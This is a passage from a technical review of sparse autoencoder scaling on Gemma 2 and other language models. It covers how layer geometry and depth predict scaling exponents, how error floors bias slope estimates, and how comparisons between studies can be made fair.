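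In the table, a score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average exponent, and a negative score is worse than that. The slope for this test comes directly from two widths, and one 9B layer is left out because its slope couldn't be calculated.

| Predictor | 2B, fit to all layers | 2B, unseen blocks | 9B, fit to all layers | 9B, unseen blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, cubic curve | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
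| Depth, cubic spline | 0.99 | −1.16 | 0.99 | −0.86 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Intrinsic dimension and curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Models based on depth fit the known layers almost perfectly but predict unseen blocks badly. Models based on geometry predict those blocks much better, which suggests that geometry carries information about a layer beyond its position. But the comparison favours geometry, because Zaher and colleagues measured it in the unseen layers, while the depth models relied on extending a curve fitted to the known ones. Any other property measured in the unseen layers might also predict well if it too affects reconstruction.

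A stricter test was inconclusive. The depth spline explained all but 1.5 percent of the variation in 2B and 0.8 percent in 9B, and geometry couldn't predict the remainder in unseen blocks. Depth also couldn't predict what geometry left unexplained. Depth and geometry overlap so much in these models that almost no variation is left to separate them.

### Curvature works mainly through the floor

To separate dimension from curvature, Zaher and colleagues used the 150 synthetic manifolds described earlier. They generated each point from a list z of d random numbers:

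x = Uz + (a/√256) Σ_j v_j cos(w_j · z + φ_j)

The first term is a flat d-dimensional patch. The second adds 256 ripples in random directions v_j, and the amplitude a controls how strongly they bend the patch. The same stopping rule applied to every width, which removes one source of doubt about the Gemma results. Dimension mattered most for the rate of improvement, and curvature mattered most for the remaining error. Dimension and curvature together explained 90 percent of the variation in the rate and 76 percent of the variation in the remaining error.

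Curvature is the better predictor of the slope in Gemma because the slopes come from fits without a floor, which make a layer with a higher floor appear to scale more slowly. In the three layers of 2B with fitted floors, the exponent above the floor stays near 0.39 as curvature increases, while the slope without a floor falls from 0.23 to 0.12. Based on the ratio of these exponents, the floor makes up very roughly 40 percent of the loss where the slope is steepest and 70 percent where it is shallowest.

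The apparent twofold difference in scaling between layers of 2B comes almost entirely from the floor, the error that extra latents don't remove. In 9B, the exponent above the floor varies between layers. It is lowest at layer 20, which also has the highest intrinsic dimension of the three layers tested. This matches the synthetic results, but it is only one layer.

In each model, ranking the layers by fitted floor gives the same order as ranking them by curvature or by dimension. With three layers per model, random orderings would match in both models one time in 36, so this is suggestive at best.

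The same problem affects a comparison with GPT-4. Zaher and colleagues note that the slope in Gemma peaks about five-sixths of the way through the network, within about 0.03 of GPT-4's value of 0.181 at the same relative depth. But 0.181 is the exponent above the floor, while the Gemma slopes include the floor, which Zaher and colleagues recognise lowers them. The resemblance is weaker when both numbers include the floor, because the GPT-4 formula then gives a total slope of only about 0.10 over similar widths, compared with roughly 0.15 in Gemma.

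### Limits of the Gemma data

Most layers have SAEs of only two widths, 16K and 65K latents in the 2B model and 16K and 128K in the 9B model. Two points are enough to fit a straight line but can't show whether the curve bends, so Zaher and colleagues could fit floors at only six of the 68 layers.

The training budget also varies with width. Gemma Scope trained its SAEs on 4 billion tokens at 16K latents, 8 billion from 32K to 524K, and 16 billion at 1 million. If 4 billion tokens are enough at 16K and the requirement grows as N^0.65, SAEs with 65K latents needed about 10 billion and those with 128K about 15 billion. The 128K SAEs in 9B then got about half the tokens they needed, while the 65K SAEs in 2B got about four-fifths, which would make slopes in 9B look shallower. Zaher and colleagues estimate that SAEs with 1 million latents got about a quarter.

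In the first two layers of 9B, the SAE with 128K latents even has a higher error than the one with 16K at the same sparsity. An ideally trained wide SAE would never do worse, because it could leave its extra latents unused. Every layer had the same training budget at a given width, so the budget alone can't create differences between layers, but it could exaggerate them if SAEs train more slowly on highly curved layers.

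Curvature and tangent variation are also hard to tell apart in real layers. Their correlation is 0.98, so Zaher and colleagues treat them as one signal. All the trained networks are from the Gemma 2 family, and all the measurements were taken from the residual stream.

### A layer's geometry is not a feature's geometry

The allocation model depends on the shape of individual features, but these measurements describe all of a layer's activations together. Since an activation is a sum of several features, the two shapes can be very different. Suppose every activation contains 20 circular features whose positions vary independently. Each circle has one intrinsic dimension and soon stops absorbing latents, but we need 20 numbers to specify an activation, so the layer as a whole has 20 intrinsic dimensions. Zaher and colleagues measured about 15 to 26 at the six layers where they could fit a floor.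 A layer can therefore have a high intrinsic dimension even if none of its features could take over a dictionary.

High measured curvature doesn't require feature manifolds either. If a layer has only discrete features that vary in strength, all activations that contain the same set of features lie on one flat piece, and a different set gives another flat piece. A neighbourhood of 200 activations could include several of these pieces, so more variance would fall outside its main directions, as it would on a curved surface.

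This suggests a different explanation for the correlation. In layers where each input contains more features, the intrinsic dimension is higher and neighbourhoods are more likely to mix different flat pieces. An SAE with 50 active latents would also reconstruct these layers less well. Geometry would then predict the slope even without tiling. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation against the Gemma data. While it remains possible, the results support an influence of geometry on SAE scaling but don't confirm the tiling regime.

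### Error that stays as width grows

Further evidence on the floor comes from *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, in which Engels, Smith and Tegmark looked inside the SAE's error. For each SAE, they found the matrix B that best predicts the error x − x̂ from the activation x. They call the predictable part, Bx, linear error and the rest nonlinear error. The share of the activations' variance that remains as nonlinear error is

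1 − R²(x, x̂ + Bx)

where R² is the share of the variance in x that the corrected reconstruction explains. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as width grew at a fixed sparsity. The linear error shrank. At four other layers, nonlinear error also fell somewhat with width, though Gemma Scope has fewer SAEs there to establish the trend.

This split matters because a missing feature should mostly cause linear error. If an SAE has no latent for a discrete feature, the error contains that feature's direction whenever the feature is present, and a linear map can predict much of it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark therefore suspect that features without a latent are mostly in the linear part, and the SAEs they trained on each part separately support this. The SAE trained on linear error left less variance unexplained than the one trained on nonlinear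 error (54 percent compared with 59 percent), and its latents were about 5 percentage points more interpretable.

Tiles that are too coarse should leave a different, mostly nonlinear error. Suppose eight latents tile a circle and only the nearest one is active. About 95 percent of the error is then nonlinear, because the position within a tile isn't a linear function of the activation. With 16 latents, the error is about a quarter as large. If wider Gemma SAEs reduced error mainly through finer tiles like these, their nonlinear error should fall with width. It doesn't at the two middle layers, which is some evidence that discovering features accounts for more of the improvement there.

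The evidence isn't strong, since a drop in tiling error could go unnoticed if other nonlinear error is much larger. The error on a manifold with many dimensions would also fall only slowly as its tiles got finer. And if the SAE had previously missed a manifold entirely, a latent added there would mostly reduce linear error, as a latent for a new discrete feature would.

The source of the persistent error is unclear. When Engels, Smith and Tegmark replaced the SAE's encoder with a slower method that searches for better active latents on each input, unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 percent, but nonlinear error hardly changed. They propose that the SAE introduces much of this error when it represents features it has already learned. In a test on artificial activations built from an SAE's own latents, noise added to the reconstruction had a correlation of 0.90 with their estimate of nonlinear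 error. The same test failed on sums of random vectors, so the result may depend on how real latents are arranged.

Curvature could also produce persistent error, because a strongly bent surface lies partly outside the flat space that a few active latents span. Zaher and colleagues give this as a possible mechanism for the floor. In that case, the manifolds' shape would cause the floor even if extra latents were used for new features.

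### What a fair comparison needs

Comparing exponents requires SAEs of the same type, trained on similar data over the same range of widths. Each SAE should train until its error stops improving, since equal token budgets can leave wide SAEs less fully trained. No single sparsity level k is fair to every layer or model, because inputs may differ in how many features they contain. Comparing whole curves at several values of k at least shows whether the ranking depends on k.

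The floor needs at least three widths. If each width is r times the last and the losses are L₁, L₂ and L₃, the exponent above the floor is

ln[(L₁ − L₂)/(L₂ − L₃)] / ln r

The floor cancels out because it is the same in all three losses. For the example at the start of this section, with widths of 16,384, 131,072 and 1,048,576, this gives the correct exponent, 0.30. But if the middle loss is only 1 percent too high or too low, the estimate becomes 0.26 or 0.34. A fourth width provides a check, since both sets of three neighbouring widths should give about the same exponent.

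The Llama SAEs from Koriagin and colleagues come close to passing this check when trained on 1.28 billion tokens. Their four widths give estimates of 0.35 and 0.40, far above the raw slope of 0.10. With 640 million tokens, the estimates are 0.55 and 0.74. The widest SAEs are still undertrained at that point, so the curve levels off too early, as if it had a steeper exponent and a higher floor. Too little training can therefore make the raw slope too low and the exponent above the floor too high.

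Papers also need to report how they fitted the curve. Different combinations of exponent and floor can match the same points about equally well. When several solutions have the same fitting loss, the choice of optimiser determines which one the fit returns (*Ambiguous Fits*, 2026). More than half of the scaling-law papers surveyed in *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) give little or no information about their fitting procedure. Besides the exponent, a useful report would give the loss at every width, the fitted floor with its uncertainty, the number of training tokens and the number of live latents.

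The same symbol can mean different things in different formulas. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends the GPT-4 formula and reports a coefficient of 0.19 for ln N, where Gao and colleagues had −0.017. The extended formula has separate terms for the number of latents used in the reconstruction, so its coefficient describes what happens when the dictionary grows but that number stays fixed. Someone who compared the two coefficients directly might conclude that wider SAEs are worse.
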